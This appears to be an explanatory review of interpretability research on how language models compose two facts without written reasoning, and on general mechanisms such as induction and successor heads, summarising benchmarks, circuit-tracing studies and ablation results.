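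Models often write out the bridge before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. An immediate answer is harder to interpret because any intermediate step has to happen inside the model. The scores below are for immediate answers unless stated otherwise.

### Knowing both facts but missing the answer

Press and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "compositionality gap" for the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong, out of those for which it can answer both single-step questions. If a model knows both facts behind 100 questions and answers 40 of the 100 correctly, its gap is 60%.

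Small models still often fail to combine two facts that they can recall separately. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three open models with between one and two billion parameters on 20 chains of two facts. The models recalled nearly all the single facts but correctly answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-step questions in their first wording. A typical error was to give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

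The gap counts failures, so it doesn't show how the model got the other questions right. One of the 20 chains goes from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, and a model that only associates the tower with Paris would get it right.

### A test designed to block shortcuts

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways a model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. Consider the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate answer, or bridge, is 1984, and the final answer is the United States. A model could give that answer without working out the year, either because Johansson and the United States often occur together in text or because "United States" is a good guess whenever a question asks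 for a country.

Yang and colleagues took four precautions:

1. They avoided combinations of relations that link the first entity directly to the answer. The creator of a novel's main character, for instance, is just the novel's author. They also avoided names that give away the bridge, such as "University of Washington".
2. They searched 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora and discarded every question whose first entity and answer appeared in the same document, under any of their known names.
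3. They removed the specific information from each question, so that it asked only about "the year the person was born". If a model still gave the right answer, they excluded the question for that model.
4. They excluded responses that listed several candidates or wrote out the bridge.

This left 7,232 questions before exclusions for individual models. Yang and colleagues tested 41 models from nine families and measured how often each answered correctly when it knew both facts. The table gives the results for the two best models.

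| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The overall scores mostly reflect the mix of questions. The bridge is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and a country in only 166, so the same models would have scored much higher on a test with more countries. The models could use years when they wrote them down, since GPT-4o's overall score rose to 92.8% with chain-of-thought reasoning.

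Yang and colleagues also built an ordinary test for comparison, with almost the same mix of relations but no precautions against shortcuts. Average scores on the shortcut-free test were about a third of those on the ordinary one. Shortcuts may not explain the whole difference, because people and places that appear in the same document also tend to be better known, which could make the facts easier to combine.

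They also checked the questions about celebrities that Press and colleagues used. For 85% of them, the celebrity and the answer appear together somewhere in Dolma, a public training corpus. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, the figure is 100%. A model trained on similar data could have used a shortcut to answer those questions, but it may not have.

Most companies don't publish their training data, so the filter can't guarantee that the first entity and the answer never appeared together in a model's training data. OLMo 7B's training data is public, so Yang and colleagues could check all of it, in order. They found 110 questions for which OLMo could recall both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage, 12 of them after learning both facts. So even a fairly small model occasionally combines facts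 that never appeared together in its training data.

### Teaching models invented facts

Researchers don't have to search the training data if they use invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 chains of facts about fictional people. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on the single facts, meaning they trained the finished models further on new data. For 450 of the chains, the new data also included two-step questions with their answers, so that the models could learn how to answer such questions. The test used two-step questions about the other 243 chains.

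The models learned the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. On average, Llama and Qwen gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another question.

Balesni and colleagues then tried two remedies. A model runs its layers in order, so it can't use the second fact if that fact is stored in a layer before the one that works out the bridge. The first remedy was to train the first fact of each chain into Llama's lower layers and the second into higher ones, but this didn't help. Storage order was unlikely to be the whole problem, because about half the chains should have had their facts in the right order by chance. The second remedy was an extra training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge partway through the network. The model learned to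 do this on the training questions, but not on new ones.

Composition did succeed in three other settings:

- The two invented facts appeared in the same training document.
- Both facts were in the prompt, mixed with ten unrelated chains, and the model had no fine-tuning.
- The model learned one fact by fine-tuning and already knew the other from its original training.

The same-document result is weak evidence that the model took two steps. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model that reads about Russ and Showing in one document can learn to associate them directly. The prompt setting rules out an association learned in training, but it doesn't require the model to recall anything.

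Models can fail two-step questions even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models the birth years of three people, matched each of three other people to one of them born in the same year, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better, including those with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

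The most informative setting combines an invented fact with a known one. In one of 17 sets of facts, a fictional person has a favourite programming language, such as Scala, and the two-step question asks who created that language or when it came out. Llama correctly answered over 99% of the questions about the invented facts, about 65% of those about the known facts, and roughly 20% of the two-step questions. If it had combined the two facts every time it could answer the separate questions about them, it would have scored about 65% on the two-step questions. Its actual score was a little under a third of that.

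No document links a fictional person to Scala's release date, so the model can't have learned a direct association. A few of the names might contain clues, such as Nadia Hassan-Virtanen for someone born in Finland, where Virtanen is a common surname. But a favourite programming language can't be inferred from a name. The result is strong evidence that an ordinary language model can take both steps without writing anything down.

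Success can exceed 20%, because the way researchers insert a fact affects whether the model can use it to answer a two-step question. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) compared methods for changing a fact in a trained model by asking two-step questions that depended on the change. Success varied from 18% to 71%, and was higher when the model's activations at the description of the bridge resembled the ones it normally has for the new entity.

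### Practice with the second step

Balesni and colleagues were surprised that a model could combine an invented fact with a known one but not with another invented one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, suggest a possible reason. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities. The model saw every fact by itself, as well as 273,600 two-step combinations, all built from the same 95% of the facts. Its success on new combinations depended on which of the two facts came from that 95%.

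The table also includes looped models, which run the same layers twice. The natural-language data comes from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Facts that came from the 95% | Standard model | Looped model, artificial data | Looped model, natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the second | improves late in training | 0.97 | 0.98 |
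| Only the first | near chance | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Neither | near chance | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The standard model could use a fact as the second step only if it had been trained to use that kind of fact as a second step. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the upper layers. When the model answers a single-step question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. On a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up a fact themselves, starting from a bridge that exists only as an activation. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on this kind of lookup with the missing facts, but without any two-step questions, the model improved substantially on the combinations it had failed.

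This fits the results of Balesni and colleagues fairly well. Their two invented facts belong in the "neither" row, where the standard model fails. An invented fact followed by a known one belongs in the "only the second" row, if the original training gave the model practice using the known fact as a second step. This may also explain why GPT-4o did so much better with countries than with years. Ordinary text often moves from a person to a country and then to a fact about that country, but rarely from a birth year to that year's Nobel laureate. Yang and colleagues speculated about a similar explanation, but it is hard to check without the full training data.

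*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found a similar limit with a set of 100,000 individuals. In most settings, models rarely gave the correct birthday for someone's friend if two-step training had left out the people involved, even when the models could name the friend and give the friend's birthday separately.

Looping helps because the second pass can look up a fact with the same weights the model used to learn it, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that an ordinary looped model correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions about entities missing from its two-step training. They gave it about two combinations per fact, compared with 7.2 in Zhang and colleagues' study, which may account for much of the difference in results.

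Zhang and Chen then designed looped models that feed the bridge into the second pass as an ordinary input word. Two of the three variants became almost perfect when training rewarded only the final answer. But when they were trained to predict every word, as language models are, one of those two failed completely. The other peaked at 78% on average and then declined, ending between 14% and 86% depending on the run.

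These experiments also show why a new question isn't necessarily a good test. Zhang and Chen note that a model can answer new questions about familiar bridges with a second step that works only for those entities. Such a step would be closer to a collection of heuristics than to a general procedure, and only questions about unfamiliar bridges would reveal this limit. Small models trained on artificial facts may still be a poor guide to large ones, and the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) cautions that most evidence about how this ability emerges comes from such small models.

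### Newer models and longer chains

The scores from 2024 are out of date for the best models. A newer set of questions combines largely unrelated facts. A question in the same style would be "Which US state was the Nth to join the union, where N is the atomic number of carbon?" Carbon's atomic number is 6, and the sixth state was Massachusetts. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of the three-step questions correctly, but every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

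Gemini scored 60% when a count from 1 to 300 followed the question, and 46% without the count. The numbers contain no clue to the answer, so they presumably help by giving the model more positions at which to compute. Recalling a memorised answer shouldn't require those extra positions. There is a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high, because users can't switch off its reasoning and the test may have failed to detect some of it.

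GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, can handle longer chains. The evidence comes from an informal test with only 24 prompts. Several of them refer to a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor, and ask which chemical element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The capital is always Belgrade, but the prompts describe it less and less directly. The table compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol over 20 or 50 attempts per prompt.

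| How the prompt identifies Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The right answer is the same in every row, but Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer. We would expect this if the model has to work through the added steps, although longer questions could be harder for other reasons. A correct answer still doesn't prove that Astra took every step. For example, it might go straight from the Danube to Belgrade without comparing the capitals along the river. Astra reportedly runs some of its layers more than once, as the looped models do, and this may partly explain the improvement.

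A model is unlikely to answer questions as unusual as these with a shortcut that skips the intermediate step. It could easily use one for a familiar question, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, so a correct answer could come from either the shortcut or the two steps. A model may also use both at once, as Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

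## Can one prediction use a shortcut and a stepwise route at once?

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" calls for two steps, identifying the state as Texas and then recalling that its capital is Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it correctly without writing out the state. Lindsey and colleagues found that two routes to "Austin" are active inside the model on this prompt. A compositional route computes the intermediate variable, "Texas", and uses it to find the capital. A direct route runs from "Dallas" to "Austin" with no detectable intermediate variable.

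### From Dallas to Austin, with and without Texas

The researchers grouped related features by hand and traced the connections between the groups. The Dallas features activate Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activate others that push Claude to name a capital. Together, the Texas and name-a-capital groups make "Austin" more likely. Positive connections also run directly from Dallas to Austin.

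Lindsey and colleagues tested this account in Claude itself. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

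The swap is strong evidence that Claude uses the state to choose the capital, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. It is less useful for measuring how much the direct route contributes. To inhibit a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal activation, which pushes against "Austin" as well as removing support for it. Inhibiting the Dallas features can't separate the routes either, because both routes start from those features.

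### What an attribution graph leaves out

The diagram that contains both routes is an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build one. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the transcoder features active on that prompt, the possible outputs, and error terms that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. With the error terms included, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

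Each connection has a weight, which is the activation of the sending feature times the strength of its link to the receiving one. If a Dallas feature had an activation of 3 and its link to a Texas feature had a strength of 0.5, the Dallas feature would contribute 1.5 to the Texas feature. The sum of all contributions determines how strongly the Texas feature activates. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so researchers prune the graph. They typically keep about a tenth of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

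Ameisen and colleagues describe several things that the graphs miss:

- Attention: the method takes the attention pattern as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why a head attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.
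- Errors: the error terms have no incoming connections, so researchers can't trace what produced them.
- Suppression: by default the graph includes only active features, even when the answer depends on one feature keeping another inactive.
- Mechanism: the replacement model can match the original's output and still compute it differently. It predicts the effects of changing a feature reasonably well a few layers later, but much worse many layers later.

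The labels researchers give to features are also usually too coarse. A feature labelled "Dallas" might carry some information about Texas too, in which case its direct connection to "Austin" would skip less of the reasoning than it seems to.

### How two routes add up

As in addition, the contributions to each answer add up, so two routes can support the same answer without either being essential. In this example with invented logits, the route through Texas adds 4 to "Austin" and 1 to "Houston". The direct route adds 2 to each, because both cities often appear in text about Dallas. The features for naming a capital add 2 to every state capital, including "Sacramento". The last column assumes these three cities are the only candidates.

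| | Austin | Houston | Sacramento | Probability of "Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes | 8 | 3 | 2 | 99% |
| Without the direct route | 6 | 1 | 2 | 98% |
| Without the route through Texas | 4 | 2 | 2 | 79% |
| Without either route | 2 | 0 | 2 | 47% |
| Texas replaced with California | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12% |

"Austin" still scores highest when either route is removed, but removing both leaves it tied with "Sacramento". Someone who removed the routes one at a time and looked only at the answer would therefore wrongly conclude that neither matters. Replacing Texas with California changes the answer because the compositional route then adds its 4 points to "Sacramento".

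The logit difference is more sensitive than the answer, but it depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses for comparison. Removing the direct route cuts the margin over "Sacramento" from 6 to 4 and leaves the margin over "Houston" at 5. In real models, the effects may not add up this simply, because other components may compensate for an ablation, as they did in the names task when Wang and colleagues removed the name-mover heads.

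### Facts assembled from partial evidence

Adding up contributions isn't peculiar to two-step questions. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how the open model Pythia-2.8B recalls single facts, with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured what each attention head adds directly to the logits and divided that amount among the tokens to which the head attends. Four mechanisms contribute to "Italy":

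- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise many countries, with no preference for the right one.
- Mixed heads attend to both and combine the two effects.
- MLPs also raise many countries regardless of the subject.

The model predicts "Italy" because it is both a country and associated with the Colosseum. The subject heads run even when their information is irrelevant. On a prompt that asks for Michael Jordan's country, one of them still raises the score of "basketball".

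Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive when several components independently raise the right answer, have different effects on the other candidates, and favour the right answer more reliably together than alone. Their toy example is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and "false" has a fixed score of 1.5. The model answers "true" for 12, which scores 2, and "false" for 8, which scores 1. Removing either circuit would break this model, but the invented Dallas model survives the loss of either route. So an ablation can't rule out an additive mechanism just by changing the answer or leaving it unchanged.

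A subject head might also explain the direct route in the Dallas prompt, by raising the score of "Austin" whenever the text is about Dallas. This is speculative, since the two studies used different models and methods. Chughtai and colleagues also used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. They found similar mechanisms in other models, though preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

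### Several candidates for the middle step

A stepwise route can carry more than one candidate for the intermediate answer at once. In *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) gave four open models 6,547 questions that asked for facts about a celebrity's country of birth, such as its capital or calling code. They used the logit lens to read the scores of 117 countries partway through each model, then fitted a linear formula to predict the scores of the possible final answers at the end of the model from those country scores. From about two-thirds of the way through the layers on, the country scores explained over half of the variation in the final scores on average.

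The pattern suggests that the models apply the second step to many countries at once. If France scores higher than Belgium, Paris later scores higher than Brussels. The countries are alternatives for the middle step of one route, whereas a shortcut would skip that step.

A celebrity's name could also raise "France" and "Paris" independently, which would produce the same correlation. To check, Shalev and colleagues applied the formulas fitted on real people to 100 fictitious names. The model can't have stored facts about these people, yet the formulas still explained over 30% of the variation. But a French-sounding name could suggest both the country and its capital, and Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish causation.

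### Tasks with and without a visible middle step

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) compares 18 two-step tasks, mostly in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, to find out how common compositional routes are. One task goes from an English word to its opposite and then to the opposite's Spanish translation ("bogus", "authentic", "auténtico"). Another goes from a film to its director and then to the director's birth year (*Cape Fear*, Martin Scorsese, 1942). Other tasks use arithmetic, colours, reversed words and translation into other languages. Each prompt contains ten solved examples and a new input, but no instruction.

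The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and looked for the result of the middle step. They scored it by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if it was the model's top token, 0.5 if second, and 0.1 if tenth. Each example's score is its highest reciprocal rank at any layer. They kept only examples for which the model got both the separate steps and the whole task right, which left 12 of the 18 tasks with enough data.

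The English antonym appeared before the Spanish answer in nearly every example of the antonym task, while in nearly every example of the film task the birth year appeared with no sign of the director. Even similar tasks could differ. Adding 10 and doubling had a different signature from adding 100 and doubling, whose examples were spread across the whole range of scores.

Across all examples, 82% scored below 0.1 or at least 0.5. In four other models, the share was between 77% and 85%. The reciprocal rank exaggerates this split somewhat, because a middle step ranked eleventh among more than 100,000 tokens scores below 0.1, just like one ranked fifty-thousandth.

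Khandelwal and Pavlick then asked whether the route depends on how the model represents words. They tested whether adding one fixed vector to an input's embedding, its initial representation, approximates the vector the model uses to output the answer. The better this worked for a task, the less visible the middle step was (r² = 0.65, or 65% of the variation between tasks). A relation the embeddings already contain may not need a separate middle step. But the correlation comes from only twelve tasks, and it fell to 0.30 with another method of reading the activations. The fit might also be better when the answers resemble each other, as birth years do.

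The visibility of the middle step was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so the direct route often works well. Neither route closes the compositionality gap, which Khandelwal and Pavlick measured on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each:

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 49% |
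| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with written reasoning | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, with written reasoning | 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns, and the gap didn't shrink at all between Llama's 70-billion-parameter version and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter one. Some of these failures probably happen because the model has to infer the task from examples in the prompt. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap narrowed faster with size, and Llama's 70-billion-parameter version came much closer to closing it.

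### Could the middle step be there but undetected?

The logit lens finds a variable only if the model stores it in roughly the form it would use to output the word. To look up Scorsese's birth year, a model needs to represent who he is, but not necessarily in a form that would output "Martin". The method also checks only the first token of each variable. It may therefore miss representations of people more often than one-word antonyms, which would make the film task look more direct than it is.

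Khandelwal and Pavlick made two checks. In the first, they copied activations into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and looked at what it would repeat. The tasks' signatures were generally similar to those from the logit lens, but this method, like the logit lens, is better suited to words than to other forms of a variable.

The other check was activation patching between tasks that share their first step. For example, they copied an activation from a prompt that asks for the opposite of one word in German into a prompt that asks for the opposite of another word in Spanish. If the activation carries the first word's opposite, the model should favour the Spanish word for that opposite. In the antonym tasks, the score of the original answer fell by 0.95 and that of the new Spanish answer rose by 0.20. The copied activation evidently carried the intermediate result, and the model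 could use it.

In tasks that begin with a product and its company, patching had more effect on examples with a visible middle step than on "direct" examples, which had none. This is reasonable evidence that the split isn't just an artefact of the logit lens. But Khandelwal and Pavlick patched where the middle step was most visible, so the test could miss a middle step that the model represents elsewhere in the direct examples. It is therefore safest to take "direct" to mean that these methods found no middle step. The middle step also often appears in examples that the model gets wrong, so its presence doesn't guarantee that the model composes the steps successfully.

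### Two routes in one example or two groups of examples?

Khandelwal and Pavlick's split is between examples, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found two routes within a single prediction. These findings are compatible because reciprocal rank measures how visible the middle step is. Even on an example with the maximum score of 1, the model could still get part of its answer from a direct route.

As with entity binding, we can't distinguish these possibilities from averages alone. Suppose removing the middle step lowers the right answer's average margin over 100 prompts from 6 to 3. The compositional route could be contributing 3 on every prompt, or 6 on half of them and nothing on the rest. To find out which, we have to look at the effect on each prompt separately.

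The survey *Opening the Black Box* cites work in which models skip the bridge entirely on questions prone to shortcuts. The Dallas prompt is a counterexample, because Claude goes through Texas even though "Dallas" and "Austin" must often occur together in text. Lindsey and colleagues report parallel paths on almost every prompt they investigated, much like the ones Claude uses to add numbers. When Claude names Michael Jordan's sport, for example, features for Jordan and a general push to name a sport both support "basketball". Models probably use more than one route on many examples, and the balance between routes probably varies.

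### When an edit makes the routes disagree

A shortcut and a stepwise route can give different answers after researchers edit a fact in the model. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, give the example of changing the host of the next Olympic Games from Japan to France. A model that works out the continent from the host country should now place the Games in Europe, while a model that associates the Games directly with Asia may still place them in Asia.

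Ju and colleagues tested three editing methods on GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B, using 3,000 chains of two to four facts and three wordings of each question. In 15–24% of the chains, depending on the model and method, at least one wording produced the old answer even though the model answered all the single-step questions correctly after the edit. Ju and colleagues attribute these errors to shortcuts and say they make up about 20% of failures, but the percentages in their results are shares of all chains.

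The old answer was more persistent when the first entity and that answer appeared together more often in Wikipedia, which fits a direct association between them. But the old answer could also persist because the edit changed how the model answers a single-step question but not how it uses the fact in a longer chain. In that case, the model would still take both steps, with Japan as the bridge.

The researchers next looked for "shortcut neurons". They took chains whose first entity and final answer appeared together more than ten times, found the neurons that most supported the original answer in all three wordings, and set them to zero. Each cell gives the share of chains with at least one such answer before and after the neurons were set to zero.

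| Model and editing method | Old answer persists | Correct new answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 25.8% → 25.4% | 29.2% → 29.6% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 18.8% → 17.5% | 13.7% → 15.8% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.9% → 22.1% | 12.5% → 14.1% |
| LLaMA-2, MEND | 31.1% → 21.5% | 25.0% → 23.8% |
| LLaMA-2, ROME | 32.1% → 25.4% | 17.7% → 19.2% |
| LLaMA-2, MEMIT | 29.3% → 22.1% | 17.5% → 20.1% |

Erasing the neurons made the old answer less common in every case. Ju and colleagues had selected the neurons for supporting that answer, so this would have happened even if they belonged to the last stage of a compositional route. The change in correct answers is more informative, because if the neurons had mainly been overriding a working compositional route, correct answers should have risen by about as much as old answers fell. In LLaMA-2, old answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while correct answers rose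 by less than 3 points with two of the methods and fell slightly with the third. Erasing the neurons seems mostly to have replaced the old answer with other wrong ones.

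## Which mechanisms work across many kinds of input?

The year and names circuits each work on a fairly narrow kind of sentence, but a few mechanisms do one job on a much wider range of inputs. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that turn an item such as "Monday" or "7" into the next one in its sequence. In Llama 3.1 8B, one addition module handles both ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours.

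Researchers call all of these mechanisms general, but the word can mean that a mechanism works across different tokens, tasks, wordings or models. Evidence for one kind of generality isn't evidence for the others. For example, an attention head could increment every number correctly and still exist in only one model.

### Induction heads

Induction heads, which also appear in the names circuit, were the earliest such case. They continue "A B … A" with B, and they depend on an earlier "previous-token head", which copies information about each token to the token after it. The position of B therefore holds information about A. When A appears again, the induction head attends to the position with that information and copies its token, B. This procedure does not depend on which tokens A and B are.

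The induction mechanism also appears in models of different sizes. It needs only two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The 3-million-parameter model in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) has this architecture, with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. Gould and colleagues credit work from 2022 with finding similar heads in larger models.

But tasks vary in how much they depend on these heads. When Xu ablated the induction heads of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, accuracy on the names task fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points. On prompts that say where two people live and then ask about one of them, accuracy fell by 14 points in Pythia and 18 in OLMo. In OLMoE it fell by about 6 points, no more than after ablating random heads.

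Induction heads also don't handle all repeated patterns in the same way. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) found that induction heads in Llama-2-7B responded most strongly when a text repeated a pair of alternatives in the same order. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated one earlier head in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that could come next, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the one from the right context. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) suggests that models use one shared mechanism for repetition prompted by examples and repetition in natural text, plus others specific to each. Induction is therefore a general operation that models supplement with narrower ones for some kinds of repetition.

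### How to recognise a successor head

Successor heads produce the next item in a sequence, which copying can't do when that item isn't in the prompt. To find them, Gould and colleagues built a succession dataset from eight sequences: the numbers 1 to 200, number words up to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", days, months, the abbreviations of both, and the letters of the alphabet. Only days and months wrap round, so "Monday" follows "Sunday" but nothing follows "Z".

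An attention head's weights determine two separate things, namely which tokens it attends to and what it writes after reading them. The second part is the head's OV (output-value) matrix. Gould and colleagues tested this part by itself, using what they call the effective OV circuit:

scores = W_U × W_OV × MLP₀(W_E(t))

Here W_E(t) is the embedding of token t, MLP₀ is the first layer's MLP, W_OV is the head's matrix, and W_U is the unembedding. The result is the score the head would give each possible output token if it attended only to t and nothing else in the model intervened. For "Monday", the head passes if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day, including "Monday". A head counts as a successor head if it passes on more than half of the dataset.

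This threshold isn't very strict, because "Tuesday" has to outscore only the other days, not the whole vocabulary. Numbers make up 200 of the 294 items before counting variants such as a leading space, so a head could score high mostly from numbers. The calculation also shows only what a head would write if it attended to an item, not whether it attends to that item in real text.

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but no head in GPT-2 Large scored high enough to count as one. In Pythia-1.4B, one head scored eight times as high as the next best.

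They also checked whether the rest of the path could produce the successor without the head. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B, they converted the first MLP's output directly into predictions, using a trained version of the logit lens. These predictions were correct less than 1% of the time. After "Sunday", for example, the prediction was "morning".

Gould and colleagues tested the heads on Roman numerals, a kind of token that wasn't in the dataset. The best heads in all the Pythia models they tested did well, but those in the original Llama-7B did not.

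### What "February", "second" and "32" have in common

A head could pass the test by storing a separate successor for every item. Gould and colleagues checked whether the high-scoring head in Pythia-1.4B, head 0 of layer 12, does this. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the first MLP's output and looked for the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next item.

The most important feature for a number tended to depend on its last digit. Among numbers with the same last digit, such as 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93, an average of 58.5% had the same most important feature. This gives ten "mod-10 features", f₀ to f₉, named after the remainder when a number is divided by 10. When Gould and colleagues applied the head to f₂ alone, it favoured numbers ending in 3.

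Since 58.5% is only a modest majority, and the features could be an artefact of the autoencoder, the researchers looked for the same structure in two other ways. In the first MLP, they found that the neurons that mattered most for succession often fired with a period of 10. They also trained a simple classifier on the numbers 0 to 500 to predict the remainder after division by 10. It then classified 94 of 102 tokens from other sequences correctly, compared with about 10 expected from guessing. So the model represents "February", "second" and "32" partly by their shared remainder of 2, even though months have a natural period of 12.

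The classifier did less well on weekdays, getting only four of the seven right. A classifier for remainders on division by 7, which would seem the natural choice, got none right.

A related experiment split each token's representation into two parts, its place in a sequence and the sequence it belongs to. Adding the place of "II" to the sequence of "January" should then give "February". This worked for every pair held out from training, and for Roman numerals except I, V and X, which are also single letters. But when Gould and colleagues passed the combined representations through the successor head, it gave the right next item for 90% of the held-out pairs and only 12.5% of the Roman numerals. The head can increment Roman numerals when it receives them directly, so the split probably didn't fully separate the two parts.

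### Changing "fifth" into "seventh"

Vector arithmetic tests whether the head uses the mod-10 features when it works on other sequences. Writing r for a token's representation after the first MLP, Gould and colleagues computed

r("fifth") − k × f₅ + k × f₇

The scaling factor k depends on how strongly f₅ is present in "fifth". If the features encode the item's position, the result should behave like "seventh", and the successor head should output "eighth", which it did. The features came from numbers, so this shows that they transfer between tasks.

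When the new digit was higher than the old one, the method worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. Months also needed twice the usual scaling. With a lower digit, the edit usually failed, because the head favours items after the right answer over items before it. For the numbers 20 to 29, about two-thirds of these lower-digit edits gave a result ten too high.

The mod-10 features show no such bias, so the head must also use other information. Nor could they steer days or letters. Succession is therefore general across tokens and several tasks, but the shared features explain only part of how the head does it.

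### Successor heads in ordinary text

Gould and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages from The Pile, a public training corpus, to see when the head helps the model predict the next token. They replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average and recorded where the model's error increased. Succession accounted for about 38% of the head's total benefit.

The head passes the test for a successor head, but it also does other tasks, which accounted for much of the rest. It helps to complete acronyms, such as "GS" after "Generalized Single Step Single Solve (". It also sometimes copies an earlier token, or favours an item further along in the sequence, such as "third" when it attends to "first".

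Numbered lists are a common case in which text calls for the next item. On each of 64 numbered-list prompts, removing the successor head's direct contribution lowered the right answer's score more than removing any other head's. Gould and colleagues take this as evidence that successor heads are necessary for numbered lists. The result does show that this head is the most important one, but if they had removed it from the whole run, other components might have made up for its loss.

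### The 2026 test in three models

Xu re-examined successor heads using 118 five-item sequences of days, months, numbers and words such as "first". Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE each predicted the next item correctly more than three-quarters of the time. Because the last item is the one to increment, Xu expected the relevant heads to attend from that item to itself, and selected the five heads in each model that best fitted this pattern. The table gives the top-ranked head's attention and the drop in accuracy after ablation, in percentage points.

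| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before ablation | 78.8% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| Top head's attention to the last item | 7% | 98% | 95% |
| Loss without the five selected heads | 38.1 | 80.5 | 1.7 |
| Loss without five random heads in the same layers, average of ten draws | 21.0 | 57.5 | 21.3 |

The attention pattern differed between models. Pythia's top head put 91% of its attention on the token before the last item. It ranked first only because it attended so little to anything else.

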